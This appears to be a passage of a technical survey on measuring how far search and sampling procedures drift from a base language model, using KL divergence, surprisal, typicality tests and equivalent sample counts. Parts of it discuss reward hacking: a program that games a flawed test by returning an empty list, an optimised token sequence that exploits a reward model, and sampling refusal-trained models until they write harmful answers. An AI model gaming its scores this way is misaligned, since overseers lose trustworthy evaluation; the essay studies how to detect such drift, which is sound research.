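The penalty in this result is KL(prior ‖ search), which averages over the prior's choices. The drift of a search is KL(search ‖ prior), which averages over the search's choices, so the result doesn't prove that tree search keeps its own drift low. The two penalties also have different solutions. The usual penalty, KL(search ‖ prior), multiplies an option's prior probability by a factor proportional to e^(value/λ). The reversed one multiplies it by λ/(α − value), where α is the constant that makes the resulting probabilities sum to 1.

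The difference can be large. Treat the three sorting functions as three moves, with the values 0.8, 0.4 and 1.0 from the flawed test and λ = 0.1:

| Option | Prior | Share with the usual penalty | Share with the reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in sort | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Buggy loop | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Empty list | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| KL(search ‖ prior), nats | 0 | 0.41 | 2.15 |

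The reversed penalty is large when a search neglects options that are likely under the prior, so the buggy loop keeps more of its share. It does little to stop a search from concentrating on an option that is rare under the prior. It also weakens as the search goes on, because λ shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits.

The visit counts are still useful for measurement. If the search builds a fresh tree for every token, draws the token in proportion to the visits, and has no other source of randomness, the visit shares are its exact next-token probabilities. We can then use Amini and colleagues' estimator to measure KL divergence in the right direction.

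The searches for code described earlier work differently. The tree search of Zhang and colleagues returns a complete program found during the search, so the visit shares don't give the program's probability. The formula in *ReMCTS* contains no prior. Grill and colleagues show that formulas of this type correspond to a different divergence and behave as if the prior were uniform, which pulls the search towards visiting all its options equally rather than towards the base model. Their experiments were on Atari games and simulated control tasks, so they didn't test how closely the theory describes tree search over text.

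### Samplers with weighted candidates

Sequential Monte Carlo keeps a population of partial texts, as beam search does, but chooses which to continue at random, in proportion to their weights, instead of keeping only the highest-scoring ones. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, use it to draw approximate samples from a chosen target distribution. The target probability of each output is its base probability multiplied by a factor φ and divided by a constant Z. The factor could be e^(score/β), or 1 for a program that passes the tests and 0 for one that fails. Z is the average of φ over the base model's outputs, so in the pass-or-fail case it is the base model's pass rate.

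In the simplest version, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The base model extends each of K partial texts by one token.
2. Each text gets a weight, equal to its new predicted φ divided by its previous one. Zhao and colleagues train "twist functions" to make these predictions.
3. The sampler draws K texts from the population in proportion to their weights. Promising texts get copied and poor ones tend to disappear.
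4. The cycle repeats until the texts are complete, when the true φ replaces the prediction.
5. Multiplying together the population's average weight at every step gives an estimate of Z.

Bad predictions make the estimate of Z noisier, but it is still right on average because the predictions cancel between one step and the next. The output's own probability still can't be computed, but the estimate of Z is enough to give upper and lower bounds on the KL divergence.

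The lower bound on ln Z comes from ordinary runs, each of which gives an unbiased estimate of Z. The logarithm drops more for an underestimate than it rises for an equal overestimate, so the average log estimate, L, is at or below ln Z. The upper bound requires one exact sample from the target. The sampler places it in the population, ensures that at least one copy survives each lottery, and handles the other K − 1 texts as usual. This population is better than an ordinary one, and its average log estimate, U, is at or above ln Z. Both bounds converge to ln Z as K grows.

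Zhao and colleagues use these bounds to measure how far a sampler is from its target. A little rearrangement gives its distance from the base model:

KL(search ‖ base) = average of ln φ − ln Z + KL(search ‖ target)

where the average is over the search's outputs. Their results imply that the last term lies between 0 and ln Z − L. Substituting these limits gives

average of ln φ − U ≤ KL(search ‖ base) ≤ average of ln φ − L

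Suppose φ is pass-or-fail and every run ends with a passing program, with L at −9.4 and U at −9.0. Then ln φ is zero for every returned program, and the search is between 9.0 and 9.4 nats from the base model. The upper limit of 9.4 needs only ordinary runs. If some runs find no passing program, their estimate of Z is zero, so L is minus infinity.

In one experiment, a small model trained on children's stories generated stories, and the target was those that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one by sampling directly could take hundreds of thousands of draws, which puts the target roughly 12 or 13 nats from the base model. Weighting only the finished stories generally found none that met the threshold. When partial stories were resampled using trained predictions, the two bounds eventually met. When the predictions also influenced which tokens the model wrote, the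 bounds met with populations orders of magnitude smaller.

An exact target sample is easiest to get when the base model produces one reasonably often, so the lower bound is hardest to calculate for the rarest outputs. The method also depends on choosing at random which texts to keep. A beam search that always keeps the highest-rated texts doesn't sample from this target, even with perfect predictions.

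The older kind of beam search ranks beginnings by the language model's own probability. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them*, point out that this method is deterministic and so can't support statistical estimates. Their stochastic beam search adds random noise to each log-probability and keeps the k highest totals. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution and is passed down consistently from each beginning to its continuations, the result is an exact sample of k different outputs from the model.

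If the search drew fresh noise at every step, an unlikely beginning would need favorable draws repeatedly, and its final probability would be far lower than the probability the model assigns it.

Kool and colleagues know the chance of including each output, so they can weight the sample to estimate averages over the model's outputs, such as Z. In their translation tests, the estimates were much less noisy than those from ordinary sampling when the model's outputs were predictable, and about as noisy when the outputs were more varied. The gain comes from avoiding duplicates, so it would be small for long programs that never repeat. The search can help estimate a quantity like Z, but it ranks outputs by likelihood plus noise and ignores the proxy score, so it doesn't provide the KL divergence of a beam search that follows a reward model.

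### Evolutionary search and the choice of reference

None of these methods works for a full evolutionary search, which has too many possible histories to sum over and no simple conditional probabilities to add up. However, one half of the KL divergence is easy to get:

KL = average surprisal of the search's outputs − entropy of the search's outputs

The base model can compute the surprisal of each winning program given the original prompt. The entropy is the average of minus the log of the search's own probability, which is unknown. Entropy can't be negative, so the average surprisal is an upper bound on the KL divergence. Grouping outputs gives a lower bound, since merging outputs never increases a KL divergence. If the search always returns a program that passes the tests and the base model does so once in 10,000 attempts, the divergence is at least ln 10,000 = 9.2 nats. For the 1,000-token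 program from the previous section, the upper bound is 105 nats. These bounds are too far apart to help an engineer much.

Another option is to compare complete records of the search, including every program and every choice of parent. Suppose the reference process writes 100 independent programs from the original prompt and returns one at random, so its output has exactly the base model's distribution. The evolutionary search writes 100 programs from changing prompts and returns the best. The divergence between the records is the sum, over all 100 calls, of the divergence between the model's output distributions under the changed and original prompts, plus ln 100 for the final choice. Each call's divergence can be estimated from token probabilities.

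The total includes differences in programs that never affected the result. If the average call contributes 50 nats, the record has a divergence of about 5,000 nats, while the output has a divergence of at most 105 nats. The record's divergence is only an upper bound on the output's divergence, because different records can end in the same program.

The answer depends on the reference, which could be the same evolutionary search picking parents at random, rather than the base model with the original prompt. If both versions of the search show the model the same information, its token probabilities cancel and only the selections count. Choosing the best of 20 possible parents, when the reference chooses at random, contributes ln 20 = 3.0 nats, so a hundred such choices contribute 300 nats to the record. For best-of-n, where the only selection is the final one, this method gives ln n, about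 a nat above the usual formula. The method would also work with a model whose token probabilities are unavailable. The total is still an upper bound for the output, and many of those choices may have made no difference.

The original prompt is the right reference for measuring how unusual an output is, while the search without selection is better for measuring the effect of the scores. The difference matters because an instruction to "try a radically different algorithm" moves outputs away from the base model's ordinary ones even without any scoring, and only the first reference includes that movement in the divergence. The original prompt also needs specifying, because evolutionary searches usually start from a supplied program. A final program only a few edits from the starting one may be fairly probable given a prompt that includes the starting program, but extremely improbable given only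 a description of the task.

*Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) analyses the recombination of pieces from different outputs, a source of drift that involves no selection. In its idealised model, each piece comes from an independent base-model output and keeps its original position. The combination may be unusual for the base model even when each piece is typical of it.

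Suppose the base model names a list `items` or `data` with equal probability, and uses the same name in both halves of a program 99% of the time. Splicing halves from independent programs produces mismatched names half the time. The spliced programs' KL divergence from the base model is 0.5 × ln(0.25/0.495) + 0.5 × ln(0.25/0.005) = 1.6 nats, before any score has had an effect. These 1.6 nats would count as drift under the original-prompt reference, but not under a reference search that also recombined programs.

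Nobody seems to have published a numerical estimate of the KL divergence for a complete evolutionary run in 2025 or 2026. The recombination result is an identity for a simplified case that leaves out selection and the effect of putting earlier programs in the prompt. A direct estimate would take a lot of compute, because the missing entropy depends on how much the final program varies between runs, and each run can take hundreds of model calls to produce one final program.

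## The case for scoring each output by its likelihood

The KL divergence of an evolutionary run is hard to estimate because the final program's probability under the search is hard to compute. But the program's surprisal under the base model, which is the negative log of its probability, can be computed by running the model once on the original prompt followed by the finished program.

The surprisal calculation uses nothing from the search except the text it returned, so it works for any search. A deterministic tree search is no harder to score than best-of-n, and the engineer doesn't have to decide which parts of the procedure count as random. Surprisal also describes the specific output that someone is about to use. KL divergence averages over everything the search might have returned, which is less helpful for deciding whether to run a particular program.

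Researchers already use the measure to study reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) calculated the base model's perplexity for answers written by trained models. These perplexities fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so the trained models were mostly writing things that the base model already tended to write. *SAGE* (2026) treats answers with unusually high base-model perplexity as a sign that a trained model has found new ways of reasoning.

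### How surprisal relates to KL divergence

As the previous section noted, the KL divergence of a search equals its average surprisal minus the entropy of its outputs. This is because the logarithm of a density ratio is a difference of two logarithms. Rearranging gives

average surprisal = KL(search ‖ base) + entropy of the search's outputs

For the three sorting functions in the first section, this is 1.72 = 0.82 + 0.90. The base model's divergence from itself is zero, so the average surprisal of its own outputs equals its entropy.

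With long texts, the entropy is usually much larger than the drift. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) generated passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large. Ordinary samples had a perplexity of 22.73, which is 3.12 nats per token, or about 625 nats for 200 tokens. Current models predict text far better than GPT-2, but even the predictable 1,000-token program from earlier sections has a surprisal of 105 nats. The drift from best-of-100, measured as KL divergence, is at most 3.6 nats.

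A drift of 3.6 nats is nearly undetectable in a total surprisal of 625 nats, because ordinary samples vary by much more than that. If each token's surprisal has a standard deviation of 2.5 nats and the tokens vary independently, the total for 200 tokens has a standard deviation of 35 nats. The search can also change the entropy of the outputs. If 1% of the base model's answers are very short and short answers score higher, best-of-100 could lower the average total surprisal by hundreds of nats while drifting by no more than 3.6 nats.

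The density-ratio limit from the second section caps how often best-of-n can return an output with an unusual surprisal. If one base-model sample in 100,000 has a surprisal outside some range, then at most one best-of-100 output in 1,000 does. An output far outside the range therefore suggests that the search had a stronger effect than choosing among 100 samples.

### A strange sequence used 1% of the time

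Surprisal is most useful when a search returns something bizarre only occasionally. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for token sequences that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha would score highly. Their optimiser revised a 133-token sequence over 1,000 rounds, and nothing required the result to read like text. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with −0.33 for the base model, Llama 2-chat.

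Llama 2-chat gave this sequence a log-probability of about −1,340. That is 10.1 nats per token, close to the 10.4 nats for a token picked at random from its vocabulary of 32,000.

Suppose a system behaves like Llama 2-chat 99% of the time and returns this sequence the other 1%. When an output's new probability α is small but far above its base probability, the KL divergence is roughly α × (ln α + surprisal):

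0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats

The average reward rises by only 0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.026. A system that always returned one of the best 1 in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary outputs would have the same KL divergence and, according to Kwa and colleagues, would gain far more reward.

These two systems have the same KL divergence but behave very differently. Surprisal separates them as soon as the strange sequence appears, since 133 tokens at GPT-2's perplexity would come to only about 415 nats. If the first system used the sequence once in 10,000 outputs, its KL divergence would be 0.13 nats, which is below the best-of-2 bound of 0.19. The sequence itself would still have a surprisal of 1,340 nats. (A later section covers the theorems that Kwa and colleagues prove about rare, extreme rewards.)

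### Why the likeliest outputs are odd

A low surprisal does not show that an output is typical, because a typical sample is very different from the most probable output. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains this with a sequence of biased coin flips.

Suppose the coin lands heads 80% of the time and we flip it 100 times. The most probable sequence is all heads, which has a surprisal of 22 nats and comes up about once in five billion attempts. Any particular sequence with 80 heads and 20 tails has a surprisal of 50 nats, so it is about a trillion times less probable. But there are 5 × 10²⁰ such sequences, and together they come up 10% of the time.

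The typical set consists of sequences whose surprisal per symbol is close to the entropy. For long sequences of independent symbols, nearly all samples fall in this set, but the most probable sequence usually doesn't. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) extends this kind of result to the perplexity of language models, whose tokens are far from independent.

Searching for the most likely text gives strange results. Holtzman and colleagues compared several ways of generating text from GPT-2 Large, including greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and the older kind of beam search. The surprisals below are calculated from their perplexities.

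| Source of text | Perplexity | Surprisal of 200 tokens (nats) | Passages stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 78 | 28.94% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 81 | 73.66% |
| Human writing | 12.38 | 503 | 0.28% |
| Ordinary sampling | 22.73 | 625 | 0.22% |

When a language model was used to continue a news story about unicorns, a wide beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. The model gave a phrase a higher probability with each repetition, which reinforced the loop.

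In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used exact search to find a machine translation model's most probable output for each of 2,169 sentences. Adding a token can only lower a text's probability, so the search could safely drop any beginning that was already less probable than a complete translation it had found. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, fell from 30.3 with ordinary beam search to 2.1 with exact search.

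These are old results on weak models, but a similar problem later appeared in larger ones. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, found that the most probable output of LLaMA-7B was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The rates were lower, 16% and 7.7%, for versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reported that reasoning models still get stuck in loops under greedy decoding.

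Better training might not fix this. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good possible abstracts. In a fraction ε of the training data, one of ten bad outputs replaces the abstract. A perfectly trained model then gives each bad output a probability of ε/10 and each good abstract a probability of about 1/2¹⁰⁰. Each bad output is more probable than any good abstract once ε exceeds 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If ε is one in a trillion, each bad output has a surprisal of 30 nats and each good abstract has 69, but sampling from the model would almost never produce a bad output.

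The same thing can happen with an exploit. The empty-list function has a surprisal of only 4.6 nats, while a proper solution to a harder task might have 105. An alarm triggered only by high surprisal would miss the exploit and flag the proper solution.

Comparing outputs of the same length helps. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable output of a given length, up to 12 tokens, and found that the results were nearly always fluent once the length allowed a complete sentence. But this doesn't rule out bad outputs of the right length, such as a "translation" that repeats the original sentence.

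High-likelihood outputs can also be good. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) sampled from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution, which favours outputs that were already probable. Without extra training, the base model's single-attempt answers to reasoning problems were about as good as those from a model trained with reinforcement learning. The method still samples at random rather than seeking the single most probable text.

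Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, found that an answer's probability often predicts whether it is correct across different questions, but is not a good indicator among repeated answers to the same question. A search compares outputs for a single prompt, where likelihood was less informative.

Variety can also collapse even when every output has low surprisal. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), one model trained with reinforcement learning gave 16 identical answers to a problem, and the base model assigned that answer a high probability. The perplexities of the 16 answers look ordinary, so the collapse shows only when the answers are compared with each other.

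### Typicality tests

If outputs can be suspiciously probable as well as suspiciously improbable, an obvious fix is to flag both. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) built such a test for image models in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. They wanted to explain an earlier finding that a model trained on small photos of animals and vehicles gave a higher likelihood to photos of house numbers than to photos like its training data, although it never generated house numbers.

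Their test estimates the model's entropy from the average surprisal of its training images. It then takes many random batches of held-out images and records how far each batch's average surprisal is from that estimate. The threshold is the 99th percentile of these distances, and the test flags any new batch whose average surprisal is further than that from the estimate, in either direction.

For the model of animals and vehicles, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number photos and 100% of batches of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of batches. A single long text may be enough, because its many tokens play a similar role to the photos in a batch. The beam search output, at 78 nats, would stand out from ordinary samples at around 625 nats, and so would the strange sequence from Kwa and colleagues.

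The test can't detect unusual outputs whose surprisal is ordinary. Another of Nalisnick and colleagues' models, trained on pictures of clothing, gave pictures of letters almost the same range of likelihoods as pictures of clothing. The test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 letters, which is below its 5% false alarm rate on clothing.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) explains such failures with the identity above. Average surprisal is the sum of KL divergence and entropy, so low entropy can offset a large divergence. For example, a deterministic search that always returns the same 200-token passage, with a surprisal of 625 nats, would pass the test every time. Its entropy is zero, so its KL divergence is the full 625 nats.

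Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this kind of problem remains even if the model is perfect. For continuous data, likelihood is a density and depends on how we describe the data. Stretching part of a scale lowers the density there without changing the objects. They argue that whether something is an anomaly shouldn't depend on such a reversible change of description.

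They prove that, under mild conditions, some reversible change of description gives every point any density we like. Another can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Density thresholds and typicality tests therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of description.

The proof doesn't apply directly to text, because a text has an actual probability and reversible relabelling doesn't change it. Le Lan and Dinh point out that a similar problem comes from deciding what counts as a separate output. Suppose the base model can write one sorting method in a million equally likely ways, each with probability 10⁻⁸, and another in only one way, with probability 10⁻⁶. Each text using the first method has a surprisal of 18.4 nats, against 13.8 for the text using the second. But the base model uses the first method 1% of the time, which makes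 it 10,000 times as common as the second.

### Comparing the base model with a second distribution

One repair is to compare the base model's probability for an output, p(y), with its probability under some other distribution, r(y). The engineer has to fix r before seeing the output. If y really is a sample from the base model, then

P( r(y)/p(y) ≥ c ) ≤ 1/c

The average of r(y)/p(y) over the base model's outputs is Σ p(y) × r(y)/p(y) = Σ r(y), which is at most 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 reaches c or more at most 1/c of the time. So an ordinary sample has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a ratio of 1,000 or more, however long the text is and however high its surprisal.

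Suppose r gives the empty-list function a probability of 0.5 because the engineer already suspects that trick. The ratio is then 0.5/0.01 = 50. An ordinary sample would give a ratio this high at most 2% of the time, so the test can flag the function despite its low surprisal.

An engineer must choose r before seeing the output, because an r chosen afterward could give that output a probability of 1, making the ratio 1/p(y). Every ordinary 200-token sample from GPT-2 would then appear to be evidence against the base model at odds of e⁶²⁵ to one. Anyone who treats high surprisal as proof that an output is abnormal makes the same mistake.

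The test's power depends on r. For the 133-token sequence found by Kwa and colleagues, a natural choice of r might be the uniform distribution over tokens. The sequence has a surprisal of 133 × ln 32,000 = 1,380 nats under this r, 40 more than under Llama 2-chat. The likelihood ratio of r to Llama 2-chat is therefore e⁻⁴⁰, so the test misses this sequence even though it is highly unusual.

A threshold on surprisal detects it and fits the same framework. Suppose one ordinary sample in 10,000 has a surprisal above some threshold. If r is the base model restricted to those samples, the ratio is 10,000 for every output above the threshold and zero for the rest. A typicality test works the same way, with r as the base model restricted to outputs outside the usual range. An engineer can also average several choices of r. Averaging ten lowers the log ratio by at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats compared with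 the best one alone.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out another advantage. The search's entropy adds equally to its average surprisal under p and under r, so it cancels when we subtract:

average of ln( r(y)/p(y) ) = KL(search ‖ base) − KL(search ‖ r)

The last term can't be negative, so the average log ratio is a lower bound on the KL divergence. This works even for an evolutionary search whose output probabilities are unknown. An engineer could train a copy of the base model on the winning programs from earlier runs and use it as r. If later winners averaged 105 nats under the base model and 60 under the copy, the search's KL divergence would be at least 45 nats. That is much tighter than the 9.2-nat bound in the previous section, but it takes many runs, which loses one of surprisal's main advantages, that it needs only one output.

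Le Lan and Dinh also regard ratios as more promising than plain densities, because a reversible change in how the data is represented affects both distributions equally. Using a ratio requires an explicit guess about what the anomalies look like. Researchers working on images have made this guess using randomly altered training images and ordinary image compression, among other methods.

### Randomness deficiency

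Algorithmic information theory offers a choice of r that requires no guess about particular tricks. The Kolmogorov complexity K(y) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints y. Setting r(y) = 2^(−K(y)) gives more weight to outputs with short descriptions, whatever makes them short. The base-2 logarithm of r(y)/p(y) is then

randomness deficiency = surprisal in bits − K(y)

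*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* interprets this kind of test as a likelihood ratio between a proposed distribution and a fixed universal alternative. *Problems of robustness for universal coding schemes* (2008) gives a version of the guarantee using a quantity closely related to K. In this version, a sample drawn from the proposed distribution has a deficiency of m bits or more with probability at most 2⁻ᵐ.

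The biased coin shows why the subtraction helps. In 1,000 flips, a typical sequence has a surprisal of about 722 bits, and its shortest description is about as long, so its deficiency is near zero. All heads is the most probable sequence, with a surprisal of only 322 bits, but the program "print 1,000 heads" is very short, so its deficiency is around 300 bits.

No program can compute K(y) for every text, so a practical test needs a substitute. *Adjusted Kolmogorov Complexity of Binary Words with Empirical Entropy Normalization* (2025) uses the length of the compressed file and rejects randomness when the gap is large enough. The same method works with a language model's surprisal. If the compressed files can be decoded unambiguously, 2^(−length) sums to at most 1 over all texts, so the guarantee still holds. But an ordinary compressor is much worse than a language model at predicting prose,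 so the test would mostly detect crude patterns such as long loops.

Even a perfect compressor wouldn't be ideal, because computers usually generate "random" samples from a short seed, perhaps 64 bits long. Given the base model, that seed and a short sampling program can reproduce a 200-token passage whose surprisal is 900 bits. The passage's true deficiency would therefore be hundreds of bits, even though no search or score was involved.

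## The case for converting search into an equivalent number of samples

KL divergence and surprisal are both measured in nats, and few people have a feel for what 14 nats means. An equivalent sample count is easier to grasp. For example, an engineer might learn from it that a beam search did as well as best-of-1,000,000 would have. One version of the count requires only scores, so it works for any search whose result has a score, including an evolutionary run whose output probabilities nobody can calculate.

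The count also puts sequential search on a scale that researchers already understand. For best-of-n they have a formula for the divergence, a limit on the density ratio and, from Gao and colleagues, curves of how the gold score changes with n. (A later section looks at whether searches with equal counts do equal harm.)

"Equivalent" can mean three different things:

- The score-matched count is 1/w, where w is the chance that one base-model output scores at least as well as the search's output.
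- The divergence-matched count is the n that solves ln n − (n − 1)/n = KL, where KL is the search's divergence from the base model. For large n, it is about e^(KL + 1).
- The compute-matched count is the number of complete outputs that the base model could have written with the same number of tokens.

The equivalent number of samples can be much larger than the number of complete outputs that would use the same number of tokens. The earlier blockwise search, with 16 candidates for each of eight blocks, generates as many tokens as 16 complete outputs, but its divergence can be as high as 14.7 nats. At that divergence, the formula gives n ≈ 6.5 million.

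| Search | Compute-matched n | Divergence-matched n | Score-matched n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 complete outputs | 100 | 100 | 179 |
| Draw outputs until one scores in the top 1% | 100 on average | 271 | 272 |
| Better of 2 candidates for each of 100 symbols | 2 | 1.3 million | 3.5 million |
| Best of 16 candidates for each of eight blocks | 16 | at most 6.5 million | depends on the score |

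The third row is the earlier example of a text made of independent symbols, and its score-matched count is for a text with 75 good symbols. In the first two rows, the score-matched count comes from averaging ln(1/w) over many runs. The plain average of 1/w would be infinite, because a very lucky run can have an extremely small w.

Converting nats to samples magnifies any uncertainty in the divergence. When the blocks are fairly predictable, the blockwise search's true divergence could be from 10.2 to 14.7 nats, or between 73,000 and 6.5 million samples. The reduction in samples also seems smaller in practice than these figures would imply. Beirami and colleagues agree that the "effective n" of blockwise search should grow exponentially with the number of blocks, but they report that it generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and divergence with an n only about ten times smaller.

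### Optimisation power in bits

The score-matched count goes back to a blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Yudkowsky starts with a ranking of all possible outcomes and a measure of how common each one is without optimisation, then adds up the share of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved. If that share is w, the optimisation power is log₂(1/w) bits. A share of one in a million gives about 20 bits.

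For a language model, the proxy score ranks the outputs, and the base model provides the probability measure over them. A later review, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), calls this measure a default distribution.

The choice of measure strongly affects how much optimisation a task appears to take. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader compared outputting 10 million identical bits with outputting a 10-million-bit MP3 file of a nice song. If every string is equally likely by default, the identical bits take 9,999,999 bits of optimisation and the song takes fewer, even though a few lines of code can produce the identical bits. Yudkowsky replied that the identical bits really would be harder to produce for someone who could only try random strings.

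Using a language model as the default mostly removes this oddity. A model asked for identical digits will usually write them, so the equivalent sample count is close to 1. The original post also allows for presuming a base level of intelligence, so that we measure the improbability of solutions that would take some effort and obvious solutions count for little.

Other readers objected that the measure ignores how many attempts the optimiser made. One of them later distinguished power, the effect on the world, from effort, which depends on how the search works. The score-matched count measures power, and the compute-matched count measures effort. Dividing the first by the second shows how much more efficient a search is than best-of-n. For the symbol-by-symbol search, the ratio is about 1.75 million.

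### Sampling until a threshold

The three counts nearly agree for a search that draws complete outputs until one reaches a threshold score. If w is the base model's chance of reaching the threshold, the search takes 1/w draws on average. The output it accepts is an ordinary base-model output that happened to pass. Its probability under the search is therefore its base probability divided by w, and every passing output has a density ratio of 1/w. This gives an exact result, with no correction for ties:

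KL = ln(1/w)

By the grouping argument from an earlier section, no search that always reaches the threshold can have a lower divergence.

An engineer who doesn't know w can estimate ln(1/w) from the number of tries, M. The obvious estimate, ln M, averages about 0.58 nats too low when w is small. Beirami and colleagues' unbiased estimate, mentioned earlier, is the harmonic number H(M − 1) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1). To see why it works, note that the term 1/i appears in the sum only if the first i draws all fail, which has probability (1 − w)ⁱ. The average is therefore

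Σᵢ (1 − w)ⁱ / i = ln(1/w)

A single run still gives only a rough estimate. When w is small, its standard deviation is about 1.3 nats, or a factor of 3.6 in n. Averaging 100 runs reduces this to 0.13 nats.

Threshold sampling uses compute more efficiently than best-of-n, but it diverges further from the base model. With w = 0.01, its output beats a random base-model output 99.5% of the time, at a divergence of 4.6 nats. Best-of-100 uses the same compute on average and wins 99.0% of the time, at 3.6 nats.

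### How many base samples a divergence is worth

A theorem about importance sampling gives e^KL a meaning that doesn't depend on best-of-n. An engineer who can sample only from the base model can use importance sampling to estimate the average length of a search's outputs. The method weights each base output's length by its density ratio, so an output that is 30 times as common under the search counts 30 times. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that an accurate estimate takes roughly e^KL samples, under a condition that often holds in large systems. For a divergence of 14.7 nats, that is about 2.4 million samples.

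"Roughly" covers a lot here. With e^(KL + t) samples, the average error is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2 × √P( ln(density ratio) > KL + t/2 )

multiplied by the typical size of the quantity being estimated. Reducing the first term to 0.1 takes 10,000 times e^KL samples, although Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to make the bound tight. The second term is small only if the log density ratio is similar for most of the search's outputs. Threshold sampling meets this condition perfectly, since the ratio is always 1/w.

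The condition fails badly for the system from the last section that returned a bizarre token sequence 1% of the time. Its divergence of 13.35 nats corresponds to about 630,000 samples. But a few base samples would represent the other 99% of its outputs well, and no feasible number would include the bizarre sequence. The second term stays at 2 × √0.01 = 0.2. As *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out, averaging the logarithms of the weights dampens the influence of rare, large weights.

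*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) uses the same relation as a diagnostic. It counts N weighted samples as N/e^D samples, where D is the KL divergence of their normalised weights from equal weights. If one sample out of 1,000 carries all the weight, the set counts as one sample. This diagnostic would also miss the bizarre sequence, because 1,000 base samples would almost certainly not include it. Their weights would then all be equal, and the set would appear to count as the full 1,000.

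### Counting successes with pass@k

The simplest way to find w is to draw many outputs and count the successes. Researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k outputs succeeds. For a single problem,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − w)ᵏ

which reaches about 63% at k = 1/w. Measurements at large k show directly what the base model can reach without any steering.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues ran such a test for harmful answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models trained to refuse dangerous requests, and drew 10,000 answers to each request.

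| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Drawing 10,000 samples was therefore enough to get much of what these models had seemed unable to write. However, an automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and each extra sample gave it another chance to be wrong. With 10,000 samples per request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would, on average, flag at least one answer to 63% of harmless requests.

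For reasoning problems, the 2025 study *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given few samples per problem, but worse when given many. Some of what training seemed to add could already be obtained by sampling the base model enough times.

An average pass@k over many problems doesn't give a single equivalent sample count. Suppose half the problems have w = 0.1 and the other half have w = 10⁻⁶. The average is about 50% at both k = 100 and k = 10,000. Each problem, and each wording of it, needs its own w. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewrites of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

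If 10,000 draws produce no success, w is below about 0.0003 with 95% confidence, so the score-matched count is at least 3,300. Finding out how much larger it is requires other methods.

### Estimating a chance too small to sample

Importance sampling can estimate w by drawing samples from a different model that succeeds more often. Each success is weighted by its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the other model. Angell and colleagues created the other model by adding a vector to the original's internal activations, making harmful answers more likely. They could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ with 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. For a code search, the other model could be the copy described in the last section, which was trained on earlier winning programs.

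The other model may rarely produce some kinds of successful output that the base model produces. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that an estimate from too few samples then tends to be too low, so the equivalent sample count is too high.

In the pass-or-fail case, the constant Z from Zhao and colleagues' weighted sampler equals w. The earlier example's bounds on ln Z, −9.4 and −9.0, put the score-matched count between 8,100 and 12,100.

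Extreme-value extrapolation needs no successes, because it fits a curve to the highest scores in a sample and extends it. The result can depend heavily on the choice of curve. Suppose 1% of base outputs score above 50, 0.1% above 60 and 0.01% above 70. The fraction seems to fall tenfold with every ten points, so a search that scored 110 would have w = 10⁻⁸ and a count of 100 million. But a normal distribution that matches the 1% and 0.01% points puts the 0.1% point at 61, which would be very hard to tell from 60 in a sample of 10,000. Under that distribution, the count for a score of 110 is about 26 billion.

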